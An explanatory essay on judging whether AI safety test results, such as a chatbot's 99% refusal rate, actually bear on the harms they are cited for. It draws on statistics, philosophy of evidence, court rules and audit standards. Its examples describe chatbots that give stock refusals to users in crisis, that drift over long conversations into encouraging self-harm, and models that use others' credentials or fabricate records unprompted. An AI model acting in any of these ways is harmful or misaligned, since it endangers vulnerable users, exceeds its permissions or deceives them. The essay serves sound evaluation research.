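# Does the Test Address the Failure? Judging the Relevance of Evidence in AI Governance

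## Failures, controls and the tests offered as evidence

AI governance is the body of laws, standards and company practices that guide how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it relies on tests. Developers run a new model through thousands of questions before releasing it, regulators ask to see the results, and a hospital or bank may read them before buying. They all want to know whether some harm will happen, but a test can rarely measure that directly. It measures something else, such as how often the model refuses dangerous requests. Whether such a measurement is evidence about the harm is a question of relevance that philosophers of science, auditors, doctors and safety engineers studied long before AI developers needed an answer.

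Suppose a company runs a chatbot for the general public. Some of its users will be thinking about suicide, and the company must stop the chatbot from encouraging any of them to hurt themselves. Before the company releases a new version, its safety team writes 1,000 messages asking for help with self-harm and sends each one to the model in a new conversation. The model refuses 990 of them, and the company offers this 99% refusal rate as evidence that the new version is safe for people in crisis.

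Even if nobody picked easy prompts and the count is right, the refusal rate is weak evidence, because very different chatbots can score 99% or better on blunt, single requests. One chatbot recognizes distress, keeps talking, and steers the user toward a person who can help. Another handles the first message well but over forty messages starts agreeing with whatever the user says, including that nobody would miss them. A third refuses anything that touches on death, so a user who reaches out gets only a stock sentence. The company needs to tell the first chatbot from the second, but both have the same refusal rate.

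Both faults are plausible. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warned in November 2026 that people get harmful material out of a model by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message may fail by the fifth. Ryan also quotes the company on blanket refusal: "When a user is in crisis, simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure."

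A test aimed at the drifting chatbot would use conversations of several turns in which the risk escalates, as Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* recommends, with separate scores for harmful answers and for needless refusals. As a rough guide, *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* suggests at least 100 distinct items for a test of that kind, compared with 1,000 for a test made of single messages. The newspaper Business Standard reports that when Anthropic grades simulated conversations, one inappropriate reply at any point fails the whole conversation, so the drifting chatbot would fail even if it handled the first message well.

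### From failure to decision

Six links connect the harm that worries the company to what the company finally does: failure, control, claim, test, result and decision.

A failure is a specific event that the company wants to prevent, described by who is harmed, how, and in what setting. An example is "A user who has told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts, in a long conversation on the phone app, gets replies that encourage them to act", whereas "The chatbot is unsafe" is too vague. Leaving such a user with a stock refusal is a separate failure and needs its own description, because a company can easily reduce one by causing more of the other.

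A control is any measure meant to prevent the failure. In the example, the control is the safety training that teaches the model how to respond to someone in distress. The company could also add a filter that scans replies or have a person review worrying conversations, and a legislature could impose a legal duty. Holding back a release is also a control.

The claim is what the evidence has to support, for instance that fewer than one in 100,000 conversations with users in crisis contain a reply that encourages self-harm. In practice, the claim is often missing. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic publish the results of tests for dangerous capabilities but usually don't explain why those results indicate safety. Readers who see "99%" without a stated claim will infer one themselves,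 probably a generous one.

The test is the procedure whose result someone offers as evidence. Here it consists of the 1,000 prompts, the way the team sent them, and the rule for counting a reply as a refusal. The result is 990 refusals under those conditions, which nobody needs to dispute. The decision is whether to release the new version, delay it, or add a filter first.

Good test design tends to start with the decision and work back to the test. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. In its running example, an official must decide whether to allow an AI system that might help software developers with no security training to attack critical infrastructure. The official worries only about developers who already work at the facility. These insiders know the network, so skill at scouting a target from outside hardly matters, while skill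 at moving from one machine to another inside the network matters a lot. If the official had worried about outsiders instead, the same scouting test would have been relevant. The example also sets a threshold in advance, which the system crosses if it can produce code that moves through the network and does damage 10% of the time.

Governments have begun to recommend the same discipline. In 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It tells evaluators to decide why they are testing before they develop or run any tests. They should then define precisely what they want to measure and justify why the test they chose is relevant.

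### The main kinds of test

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers, usually by computer. The company's 1,000 prompts are a benchmark. Some benchmarks are multiple-choice, and others allow open answers, which a program, often another language model, grades against a written rubric. Because the questions stay the same, a developer can run them on every new version to see whether an old fault has come back. OpenAI describes using benchmarks this way in *How we measure alignment*. But no human subjects take part, so a high score does not imply that people who use the model will do better at real tasks (*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, 2026). Scores also rise for the wrong reason when the questions have leaked into the model's training data.

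In a red-team exercise, people or programs actively try to make the system fail. For the crisis chatbot, a psychologist might play a distressed user for an hour and change approach whenever the model responds well. OpenAI gives similar work to AI agents, which alter a task, watch the response and adapt their next attempt. Those agents have found models using other people's credentials to finish a job and fabricating records without telling the user. One such discovery shows that the failure can happen, but not how often ordinary users would run into it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) also finds that teams usually stop as soon as harmful content appears, so nobody learns whether a user could act on it, and that their reports rarely compare the result with what a motivated person could manage using an ordinary web search.

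A trial with human participants can supply that comparison. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without the AI system, then compare how the groups do. If access to the system improves people's performance, the improvement is the uplift. Random assignment lets researchers say that access caused the difference, provided they run the trial well. Problems arise if volunteers in the comparison group use a chatbot of their own, or if the developer updates the model halfway through. The crisis example is harder to test because no responsible ethics board would let researchers expose suicidal volunteers to a chatbot that might encourage suicide. A trial would have to measure a milder proxy for the harm, such as whether people with low mood go on to contact a friend.

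An audit of records examines what an organization has written down, such as test logs, approvals and incident reports. An auditor of the crisis chatbot might check whether reviewers opened the conversations that a filter had flagged, and how long each one waited. An audit's value depends heavily on the auditor's access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces that the company has begun to give a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access much like an employee's, because the company cannot publish all the information relevant to its safety work. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Its task is wider than reading records. A serious audit of records needs the same kind of access, though even then the auditor sees only what somebody recorded.

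Monitoring after release covers real use. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system in which Claude, right after replying, writes a short safety assessment of the conversation for later review. With the model Claude Fable 5, the system caught 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) had flagged. For high-priority conversations the share was 94%, and the false-positive rate was 1%. Because the 78% is measured against the classifier's flags, it does not account for harmful conversations that both programs missed. Monitoring may also detect a failure only after it has harmed someone, and OpenAI cautions that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect at all.

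### Who relies on the results

Developers have the most immediate use for these tests. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) lists the decisions that depend on its safety tests: whether a model is ready for release, which safeguards to release with it, and what the next round of safety training and research should focus on. OpenAI also tracks signs of misbehavior during training and uses them to decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run.

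Outside evaluators run their own tests or examine the developer's. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) treats their work as additional evidence for claims about what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Regulators need test results to judge whether a developer has met its obligations. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, requires developers to show that their evaluations have external validity, meaning that the results also apply outside the test.

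Buyers are furthest from the test and may see only a summary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency, expects sound benchmark reports to inform purchasing but acknowledges that benchmarks cannot meet every objective. A later NIST draft addresses that problem by giving organizations a structured way to build tests around their own objectives rather than rely on one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

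The 99% refusal rate can be much more useful to some of these readers than to others. If the company's previous version refused 93% of the same prompts, its engineers learn that the new version refuses more blunt requests. But a school choosing a chatbot for teenagers learns almost nothing from the result about the long, late conversations it fears.

### The principle, and five ways to miss

A test result supports a control only if the result would probably have been different had the failure been present or likely. Statisticians make this exact by comparing the probability of the result with and without the failure. If the new version of the crisis chatbot did drift over forty messages, its refusal rate on single prompts would still be about 99%, so that rate gives no reason to think that the new version doesn't drift.

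Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, reaches much the same conclusion from laboratory biology. She learned to ask of any scientific paper what the researchers measured and what claims that measurement supports. She observes that naming the capital of Laos from memory gives different evidence about a person's knowledge of geography than picking it out of London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. She adds that this is not a criticism of the tests. A result can be valid and still not support a broader claim that someone bases on it.

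There are five ways for a test to miss its failure, and a single test can miss in several of them at once.

- The test would not have caught the failure. Suppose the chatbot encourages self-harm in one crisis conversation out of every 100,000. A test of 1,000 realistic conversations would then come back clean about 99 times in 100. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, audited eight sets of tests and found current benchmarks adequate for frequent harms and several orders of magnitude short for rare, catastrophic ones.
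- The test measures another property. A refusal rate measures refusing, and the company wanted to know about safe conduct toward someone in distress. Gekker and colleagues found a similar mismatch in cybersecurity, where evaluators have borrowed puzzles from a hacking competition to measure dangerous skills although some of the puzzles test general computer science.
- The property does not lead to the harm. The company might measure, quite accurately, how rarely its chatbot gives out information about methods of self-harm. If users come to harm because the chatbot draws them away from other people, a better score on that measure won't protect them.
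- The conditions differ. The safety team sent its prompts one at a time through a programming interface, while users talk to the phone app for hours. Anthropic's guidance on wellbeing tests warns against this very substitution.
- The evidence shows that a control exists and leaves open whether it works. The company may produce a written crisis policy and a log in which a reviewer signed off on every release. Both documents can be genuine even if the reviewer approves whatever arrives.

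## What makes a result relevant to a claim

Statisticians compare a system that has the failure with one that doesn't by using the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting a result if the failure is present divided by the probability of getting it if the failure is absent. A ratio of 1 means the result is irrelevant to whether the failure is present. A ratio above 1 means the failure is more likely than it seemed before the result, and a ratio below 1 means it is less likely.

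Philosophers, courts and auditors have their own definitions of relevance. They mostly agree with the statisticians about clear cases, but not about what a person must know before calling a result relevant, or about how much relevance is enough.

### Two tests and a buyer

Suppose 20% of the systems on a market have a serious fault, and a buyer can choose between two tests for it. Test A passes 99% of sound systems and 98% of faulty ones. Test B passes 80% of sound systems and 10% of faulty ones. Sellers will like test A because nearly every system passes it.

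If both tests are run on 1,000 systems, of which 200 are faulty, Test A passes 792 of the sound systems and 196 of the faulty ones. About 19.8% of the systems that pass (196 of 988) are therefore faulty. The buyer already thought the chance of a fault was 20%, so they learn almost nothing from a pass. Test B passes 640 sound systems and 20 faulty ones, so a system that passes it has about a 3% chance of being faulty (20 in 660).

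A pass on test A has a likelihood ratio of 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99, while a pass on test B has a ratio of 0.10/0.80, or 0.125. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, the odds of a fault after a pass are the odds before the test multiplied by this ratio. The odds start at 200 to 800, or 0.25. A pass on test A lowers them to about 0.2475, and a pass on test B lowers them to about 0.031.

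Test B rejects 160 sound systems out of 800, which a developer may find expensive. That expense is a reason to look harder at the systems that fail test B, but it doesn't make a pass on test A more informative.

Each result of a test has its own likelihood ratio. In test A, 2% of faulty systems fail, compared with 1% of sound ones, so a failure has a ratio of 2 and raises the chance of a fault from 20% to 33%. A pass barely changes that chance, because nearly all systems pass whether or not they are faulty. Red-team exercises are often even more lopsided. One harmful transcript proves that the failure can happen, but an afternoon without one may be very weak evidence that it can't.

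The chance that a system that passes is faulty depends on the share of faulty systems on the market as well as on the ratio. If 80% of those systems were faulty, a pass on test B would have the same ratio of 0.125, but one in three of the systems that passed would still be faulty.

### "It worked there" and "it will work here"

Somebody has to supply the two probabilities the calculation needs. Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science who works on evidence for public policy, thinks other work should come before that.

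Cartwright (2013), in *Evidence, Argument and Prediction*, defines evidence in terms of arguments. A fact is evidence for a hypothesis only relative to a good argument that has the fact among its premises. In her strict sense, a good argument has only true premises and a conclusion that follows from them deductively. Without one of the other premises, the same fact can become irrelevant to the same hypothesis. She also refuses to count a fact as evidence until somebody has laid out the argument, because unstated premises are often the doubtful ones.

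Cartwright mainly criticizes the habit of treating randomized trials as the gold standard for predicting whether a policy will succeed. A good trial establishes that the policy worked for the people in the study at the time of the study, but an official wants to know whether it will work in their own setting. Cartwright argues that this inference needs two more premises. The first is that the policy can play the same causal role in the new setting as it did in the study. The second is that the support factors, meaning whatever else the policy needs to have its effect, are present for at least some people in the new setting. Even then, the official can conclude only that the policy will help some people there.

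Both premises have failed in practice. Hardie and Cartwright (2012), in *Evidence alone is not enough*, describe how smaller classes raised reading scores in Tennessee but not in California. California lacked the support factors because it introduced smaller classes quickly and on a large scale, so schools had to hire less experienced teachers and take rooms away from other useful activities. In the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, a program that gave poor mothers food (or money for food) and taught them about nutrition improved their children's diets. The same program did nothing in Bangladesh. Hardie and Cartwright attribute this to the mother-in-law's control of food in Bangladesh, which meant that educating the mother could not play the role it had played in Tamil Nadu.

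In *Evidence-Based Policy*, a review of the book in which Cartwright and Hardie set out their method, Weinberger (2014) points out that whether the causal role carries over to Bangladesh depends on how one describes the cause. "Educate the mother" doesn't carry over, but "educate the person in power" does. "Educate the person who supervises the child" is just as general and may fit Tamil Nadu just as well, yet it gives different advice for Bangladesh. Cartwright, in *Evidence, External Validity and Explanatory Relevance*, admits that she has no recipe for choosing the right description and is sure only that it takes theory and local knowledge.

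A result may also lose its relevance when a company moves a safeguard from one product to another. Say a filter halved the number of harmful replies in a trial on the company's website, and the company now wants to rely on it in the phone app. The trial is relevant to the app only if the filter can do its job there. An engineer may know that the app sends the filter only the latest message, not the whole conversation. That could make even an excellent trial irrelevant to the long conversations the company worries about.

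Cartwright, Goldfinch and Howick, in *Evidence-based policy*, complain that probabilistic definitions of relevance "put the cart before the horse". People deliberating about a policy need to decide which facts to consider before they can work out how probable the policy's success is given those facts, so a definition that requires the probabilities at the outset can't help them choose. Cartwright also doubts that objective probabilities exist for most facts. They exist for coin flips and other arrangements that generate chances, but she thinks such arrangements are fairly uncommon.

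Cartwright and her colleagues illustrate the problem with a murder mystery. John Jones is a suspect, but he would have had to cross part of Oxford in eight minutes, which no car could do. His girlfriend knows that he keeps a cross-country motorcycle, which he could have ridden across a meadow in time. She ought to mention it now, even though it will turn out to be irrelevant if Jones never made the journey. Likewise, the engineer who knows what the phone app sends to the filter ought to speak up, even though that information may turn out to be irrelevant.

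The complaint is strong when nobody has any idea what the two probabilities are, as is usual when a new policy is under discussion. It is weaker for AI tests, because an evaluator can often build or find systems known to have a fault, run the test on them, and count how many pass. The 98% and the 10% in the buyer's example would then be measured frequencies. Cartwright's question still matters, because those frequencies apply to a new system only if its fault resembles the faults in the systems tested, and the ratio is only as trustworthy as the argument for that resemblance.

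### What courts require

American judges need a definition of relevance to decide what a jury may hear. Rule 401, in the U.S. Code's *Rules of Evidence* (2011), sets two conditions. Evidence must have "any tendency to make a fact more or less probable", and the fact must matter to the outcome of the case. Evidence meets the first condition if its likelihood ratio is anything other than 1. The second is easier to overlook. The 99% refusal rate fails it for the school choosing a chatbot, because the school's decision doesn't depend on how the chatbot handles blunt requests.

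The committee that drafted the rule explained in its notes that relevance exists only as a relation between an item of evidence and something a party needs to prove, not as a property of the item itself. The committee also recognized that relevance sometimes depends on a further fact. For example, a spoken warning helps prove that somebody knew of a danger only if that person heard it. Cartwright makes the same point with swans. A long record of white swans helps predict the color of a bird on the river until someone says that the bird isn't a swan.

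Scientific testimony must meet a further requirement. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a suit over whether a morning-sickness drug had caused birth defects, the Supreme Court told trial judges to check that expert evidence is both reliable and relevant. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a guide for judges, the Court required "a valid scientific connection to the pertinent inquiry" and called this "fit", a term it borrowed from another judge.

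The Court's example was the phases of the moon. An astronomer can establish beyond doubt that the moon was full on a certain night, and this testimony helps the jury if the question is whether the night was dark. The testimony is just as sound if the question is whether the defendant was unusually likely to behave irrationally that night, but it doesn't help unless somebody first gives good grounds for thinking that full moons make people irrational.

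### The direction of a test

Auditors have gone furthest in making relevance checkable. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the audit evidence standard from the board that oversees auditors of American public companies, defines relevance as the relation of evidence to the assertion under test or "to the objective of the control being tested". A control can have more than one objective, so evidence about it may be irrelevant to the one that matters. Under the standard, relevance also depends partly on the design of the test, particularly on whether it looks for amounts that are too high or too low.

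The accounting text *Section V Persuasiveness of Evidence* uses an example to show why the direction of a test matters. An auditor who suspects that a client is shipping goods without billing for them could trace a sample of invoices to shipping documents, or trace a sample of shipping documents to invoices. Both procedures use the same two sets of documents, but only the one that starts from shipping documents can find the problem.

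Suppose, for example, that the client made 1,000 shipments in a month and billed for 950 of them. The auditor picks 100 invoices and finds a shipment behind every one. That result was certain, because an unbilled shipment has no invoice to pick. It would have been just as certain if the client had billed for every shipment, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Checking all 950 invoices would not help either. But if the auditor picks 100 shipping documents at random, the chance of missing all 50 unbilled shipments is less than one in 200.

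Tracing invoices to shipments is a good test of whether the client has billed for goods it never sent, but finding omissions requires a different test. The accountancy body ACCA's general rule for omissions is to start from the underlying documents and check forward to the ledger. *ISA (Ireland) 500* (2022), IAASA's auditing standard on evidence, uses the example of money that a company owes. An auditor can test the debts on the company's books to see whether they are overstated, but to see whether they are understated, the auditor should look at unpaid invoices, suppliers' statements and later payments rather than the books.

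A review of an AI safeguard can easily measure the wrong kind of error. A reviewer who reads the conversations a filter flagged and finds that nearly all were harmful has learned that the filter raises few false alarms. Reading more flagged conversations won't uncover the harmful ones the filter missed. To find those, the reviewer has to start with conversations identified as harmful by other means and check whether the filter flagged them.

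Under AS 1105, a test's relevance also depends on its timing and level of detail. In AI, a test of last spring's model may not bear on the model that users have now. An average over all conversations may hide what happens in the small share that involve a user in crisis.

The standard separates relevance from reliability, which depends on where the evidence came from and how the auditor got it. Original invoices that the auditor collects in person from a well-run office are highly reliable evidence, but they are useless for finding unbilled shipments. Cartwright and Stegenga (2011), in *A Theory of Evidence for Evidence-Based Policy*, give the example of industrial magnets. Centuries of study show that these magnets can lift heavy things, but nobody would rent one to clear a load of rubbish without first checking what the rubbish contained. They argue that most ranking schemes for evidence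 grade how well a study established its result and leave the user to guess which claims the result is relevant to.

Under the PCAOB standard, an auditor needs more evidence when the risk is greater, but more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality, and quality includes relevance. A larger sample makes a test's result more precise, but this only helps if the test can detect the failure. Sample size then matters a great deal, especially when the failure is rare.

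### Where the accounts part ways

The standards treat a pass on test A very differently. It would be admissible under Rule 401, because 0.99 is not 1. Cartwright would not count it as evidence that a system is sound, because inferring soundness from a pass requires the premise that faulty systems fail the test, and 98% of them pass. An auditor would ask what the test was designed to find.

In another case, Cartwright's account is the more permissive one. John Jones, again a man, takes birth control pills. Suppose nobody who takes the pills gets pregnant. It follows that Jones will not get pregnant. The argument is valid and its premises are true, so Cartwright accepts the pills as excellent evidence that Jones won't get pregnant, and says that anyone who objects is confusing evidence for a fact with an explanation of it. But for someone who already knows that Jones is a man, learning that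 he takes the pills does not change the probability that he will get pregnant.

Her answer is defensible as far as it goes, but it would be a mistake to offer Jones as evidence that the pills work, since he would not have become pregnant without them. People make this mistake about controls. If a company adds a self-harm filter to a chatbot that only tax accountants use, a year without a harmful reply is almost no evidence about whether the filter works. The likelihood ratio is the better guide here, because calculating it requires a comparison with what would have happened if the filter didn't work.

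### Support can vanish along a chain

Most safety evidence supports its claim in steps. A score is evidence that the model has some property, and the property is evidence that users will be safe. Even when both steps are good, the score may not be evidence that users will be safe.

Weinberger shows this with a playing card example, drawing on a 1970 paper by the philosopher Mary Hesse. Somebody draws a card from an ordinary pack and reveals that it is red. That is evidence that the card is the queen of hearts, because it raises the chance from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26. The queen of hearts is certainly a queen, but learning that the card is red gives no reason to think it is a queen. Four of the 52 cards are queens, and so are two of the 26 red cards, so the chance is 1 in 13 either way. It stays the same because learning the color doubles the chance of each red queen but rules out both black ones.

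Weinberger directs this objection at a claim in Cartwright and Hardie's book that any evidence for a premise of their argument about effectiveness is also evidence for its conclusion. He adds that what they say about applying results from one place to another doesn't depend on this claim. Cartwright's strict definition avoids the problem, because if A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C. But real test results seldom entail anything about harm, so in practice evaluators rely on the kind of support that can be lost from one step of an argument to the next.

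A set of chatbots can behave just like the pack of cards. Imagine 40 candidate versions, ten of each of four types:

| Type of version | Scores 99% on refusals | Safe for users in crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled: declines the request and steers the user toward help | Yes | Yes |
| Blanket refuser: gives a stock sentence and stops | Yes | No |
| Conversational: steers the user toward help in words that the grader doesn't count as a refusal | No | Yes |
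| Careless: often complies | No | No |

Before any test, a version picked at random has a 1 in 4 chance of being skilled and a 1 in 2 chance of being safe. Suppose it then scores 99%. That leaves the 20 versions in the top two rows, so the chance that it is skilled doubles to 1 in 2. Although every skilled version is safe, the chance that this version is safe is still 1 in 2, because the high score ruled out the conversational versions as well as the careless ones.

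Support does pass along the chain from score to property to safety if, once an evaluator knows whether the model has the property, knowing the score gives no further information about safety. The chatbots don't meet this condition. Among the versions that aren't skilled, a high score is evidence against safety, because it identifies the ones that give blanket refusals.

Even where the condition holds, a result supports the final claim less strongly than it supports the intermediate one. Suppose a test result raises the chance that a model has some protective property from 50% to 90%, and that users are safe with 60% of the models that have the property and 40% of those that don't. The chance that users are safe then rises from 50% to 58%. An evaluator who can estimate the likelihood ratio for the final claim directly should do that rather than combine favorable verbal judgments about each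 step.

### The argument for the principle

Four premises lie behind the principle that a result supports a control only if the failure would probably have changed it.

1. Someone who offers a result in support of a control offers it as a reason to believe that the failure is absent, or rarer than some stated rate.
2. A result is a reason to believe this only if it makes it more probable.
3. A result makes the absence of the failure more probable only if the result is likelier without the failure than with it.
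4. A result that would have come out the same with the failure present is no likelier without it.

It follows that such a result gives the control no support.

The opening premise, about what people are doing when they cite a test, has exceptions. An engineer may run the 1,000 blunt prompts just to check whether last month's fix still works. The conclusion applies only when someone cites the result as a reason to think users are safe.

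Cartwright would dispute the premise that reasons must raise probabilities, but her account leads to nearly the same conclusion. Suppose a faulty system and a sound one produce the same result. If an argument from the result to soundness works equally well for both systems, it would prove that the faulty one is sound. At least one of its premises must therefore be false, so by her standard the result is not evidence.

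The third premise is a piece of mathematics. It follows from Bayes' theorem for anybody who isn't already certain either way.

The real disputes arise over the last premise, because "with the failure present" can mean several things. A faulty chatbot might comply with the first blunt request, or it might comply only after forty messages. The 1,000 prompts would catch the first fault and miss the second. When an evaluator reports that 98% of faulty systems pass a test, that figure is an average over the mixture of faults the evaluator had in mind, and a different mixture would give a different ratio. So nobody can judge whether a result is relevant until the company has described the failure precisely.

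The principle is stricter than this argument, however. The argument rules out only results with a ratio of 1, while the principle requires that the result would *probably* have been different. A pass on test A doesn't meet that requirement, even though its ratio is slightly below 1. The extra strictness comes from the result's use in a decision that could hurt people if wrong, not from logic.

A pass is evidence that a system lacks a failure only if passing is unlikely for a system with the failure and considerably more likely for one without it. A test that fails 90% of all systems, sound or faulty, meets only the first condition. A faulty system would probably fail, but a sound one would too, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't help distinguish them.

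### Should weak evidence count?

One objection to the stricter standard is that a pass on test A does lower the chance of a fault, if only from 20% to 19.8%, and so shouldn't be ignored. The drafters of Rule 401 thought that any standard stricter than "more probable" would be unworkable, and quoted a textbook's remark in the U.S. Code notes: "A brick is not a wall." Cartwright and colleagues call it "daft" to throw evidence away, referring to schemes that rank studies by method and then use only the top grade. They suspect that people adopt these schemes because nobody has a good theory of how to combine different kinds of evidence.

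The objection is right that weak evidence should be admitted, because several weak results can together provide strong evidence. Suppose there are five different tests, each of which passes 90% of sound systems and 54% of faulty ones. No single pass meets the principle's condition, because a faulty system would pass any one of the tests more often than not. But if the tests are independent, only about 5% of faulty systems would pass all five, compared with 59% of sound ones. A system that passes them all has less than a 2% chance of being faulty, which is better assurance than a pass on test B gives. The principle should therefore be applied to the whole body of evidence behind a decision, rather than to each piece separately.

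About 205 passes on test A would be as strong evidence as one pass on test B, but only if the passes were independent. If a chatbot passes test A because the test uses single messages, it will pass every repeat for the same reason, and the later passes add nothing to the first. Evidence accumulates when the tests miss different kinds of failure.

Weak evidence can also do harm if readers mistake it for strong evidence. Under Rule 403, a judge can exclude relevant evidence when the danger that it will mislead the jury substantially outweighs its value. Nobody screens safety reports for their readers in this way. A company that wants to publish its 99% refusal rate can reduce the danger by printing it alongside the score that a chatbot known to drift gets on the same prompts.

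## Whether the test would have caught the failure

If a company publishes the score of a chatbot known to drift beside its own chatbot's score, readers can see how a system with that fault does on the test. Without that second score, nobody outside the company can tell whether a good result came from a sound model or from a test that was unlikely to catch a fault. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, has built an account of evidence around this distinction.

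### Severe tests

According to *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025), data are evidence for a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a test that would probably have found it false if, and only if, it is false. Mayo calls that probability the severity with which the claim passed. The data have to agree with the claim, and the claim would very probably have to have done worse if it were false. The crisis chatbot's 990 refusals agree with the claim that it is safe in long conversations. But a chatbot that drifts would have refused just as often, so the claim has passed with almost no severity.

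Mayo's example is a plant whose discharged water should average no more than 150 degrees Fahrenheit. Inspectors take 100 readings, which average 152. The standard error, which measures how far a sample's average typically falls from the true average, is 1 degree. If the true average were 150, about 98% of samples would have averaged below 152, so the claim that the water is above 150 has a severity of 0.98. The claim that it is above 151 has a severity of 0.84. The claim that it is above 153 has a severity of only 0.16, because 84% of samples would have averaged above 152 if the true average were 153.

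The same readings therefore test some claims well and others badly. Safety claims are usually that something is below a limit rather than above one, which reverses the calculation. The claim that the water is below 153 has a severity of 0.84, and the claim that it is below 154 has a severity of 0.98.

Mayo uses this to explain when a negative result is evidence that an effect is absent. If a test would very probably have detected any effect large enough to matter, and it detected none, that is good evidence that no such effect exists. An insensitive test could give the same negative result even if there were a large effect.

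### The Bayesian reply

Many Bayesian statisticians think severity has no place in weighing a result. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, are more sympathetic. They want researchers to design severe tests, in which the rival hypotheses make specific and clearly different predictions, because such tests tend to produce strong evidence and seldom mislead. But they weigh the resulting data only by the likelihood ratio, which they call the Bayes factor.

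They also think Mayo's measure ignores context. Suppose the plant's water normally averaged 100 degrees, 153 was the threshold for an ecological emergency, and the readings still averaged 152. Anyone would want to act at once, yet the claim that the water is above 153 would still have a severity of only 0.16. Mayo answers that a reading 50 standard errors above normal would make her suspect the thermometer. She adds that deciding what to do about a result is separate from deciding what it is evidence for. That seems right. At 152 degrees the plant's managers have good reason to hurry because of the harm that waiting could do, but they still don't have good evidence that the water has passed 153.

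Her deeper objection is to comparing only two hypotheses when others are possible. If 30% of the swans in a sample are white, the sample favors "90% of swans are white" over "all swans are black", because a single white swan refutes the second hypothesis. But the sample is very poor evidence that 90% of swans are white. It would be the same mistake to compare a failure rate of 1% with a rate of 0.5% and conclude that the model is safe, when the company needed a rate of one in 100,000.

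The other disagreement is about reruns. Suppose a safety team has five independent sets of 200 prompts, and its model fails on 1% of prompts. Each set has a 13% chance of being clean, meaning that it shows no failures, but the chance that at least one of the five is clean is 51%. If the team publishes only a clean set, its test is much less severe than if it had run just that set, even though the published data look the same. A Bayesian can account for this by calculating the likelihood ratio for "at least one of the five sets was clean." When the model is compared with one that fails on 0.1% of prompts, this raises the ratio from about 0.16 to about 0.51, so the evidence favors the lower failure rate by a factor of about two instead of six. But readers can make this correction only if they know about the other four sets.

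Another, older objection to severity concerns base rates. *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?* (Dethier, 2025) reviews it using a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that is wrong 5% of the time in both directions. A randomly chosen person who tests positive has only about a 1.9% chance of being ill, even though the claim "this person is ill" has passed a test that it would have failed 95% of the time if it were false. Dethier concludes that Mayo is right on the narrow point, because the statisticians she follows always said to use a base rate when a good one exists. He thinks neither side has an argument that would convince the other about whether people should care more about error rates or the final probability.

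Mayo gives a counterexample of her own in *Comedy hour at the Bayesian (epistemology) retreat* (2014), a post on her blog. In a town where few students are ready for college, someone who calls every student unready will rarely be wrong, but has not tested any of them. Similarly, a reviewer who approves every model without examining any of them will have a good record as long as dangerous models are rare. There may be no trusted base rate for a new kind of failure in a new model, but an evaluator can still find out how often the test catches it.

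### What a clean run shows

The simplest case is a test in which no failure appears. Suppose each trial has the same probability p of producing the failure, and the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't affect the others. The probability of seeing no failure is 1 − p in one trial and (1 − p)ⁿ in n trials.

To turn this into a likelihood ratio, Kaur compares a model with an elevated failure rate, p₁, to a model with an acceptable one, p₀. Each model's chance of a clean run follows from the same formula, so the ratio is:

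[(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

In most of her examples the acceptable rate is half the elevated one. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean run of 458 prompts gives a ratio of about 0.1, so somebody who had thought the two rates equally likely would put the chance of the higher one at about 9%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean run of 520 prompts gives a ratio of 0.77, and the same person would go from 50% to about 44%. A clean run of a given length is therefore weaker evidence when the failure is rarer.

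A clean run also sets an upper limit on the failure rate, and calculating it needs no second hypothesis. The limit is the rate p at which a run of n trials would be clean only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it for series of more than 30 patients. The paper was written for surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations without a single death or complication.

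For 520 clean prompts, the rule gives 3/520, or 0.58%. Kaur's exact figure is 0.57%, about one prompt in 174. In Mayo's terms, the claim that the failure rate is below 0.57% has passed with a severity of 0.95. The claim that it is below one in 1,000 has passed with much lower severity. A model that fails at exactly that rate would get through 520 prompts without a failure 59.4% of the time, so the test would have exposed it only about four times in ten.

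The table gives Kaur's figures for four failure rates. The last column compares each rate with half that rate.

| True failure rate | Chance of a clean run of 520 | Clean trials needed to hold that chance below 5% | Clean trials needed to shift the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

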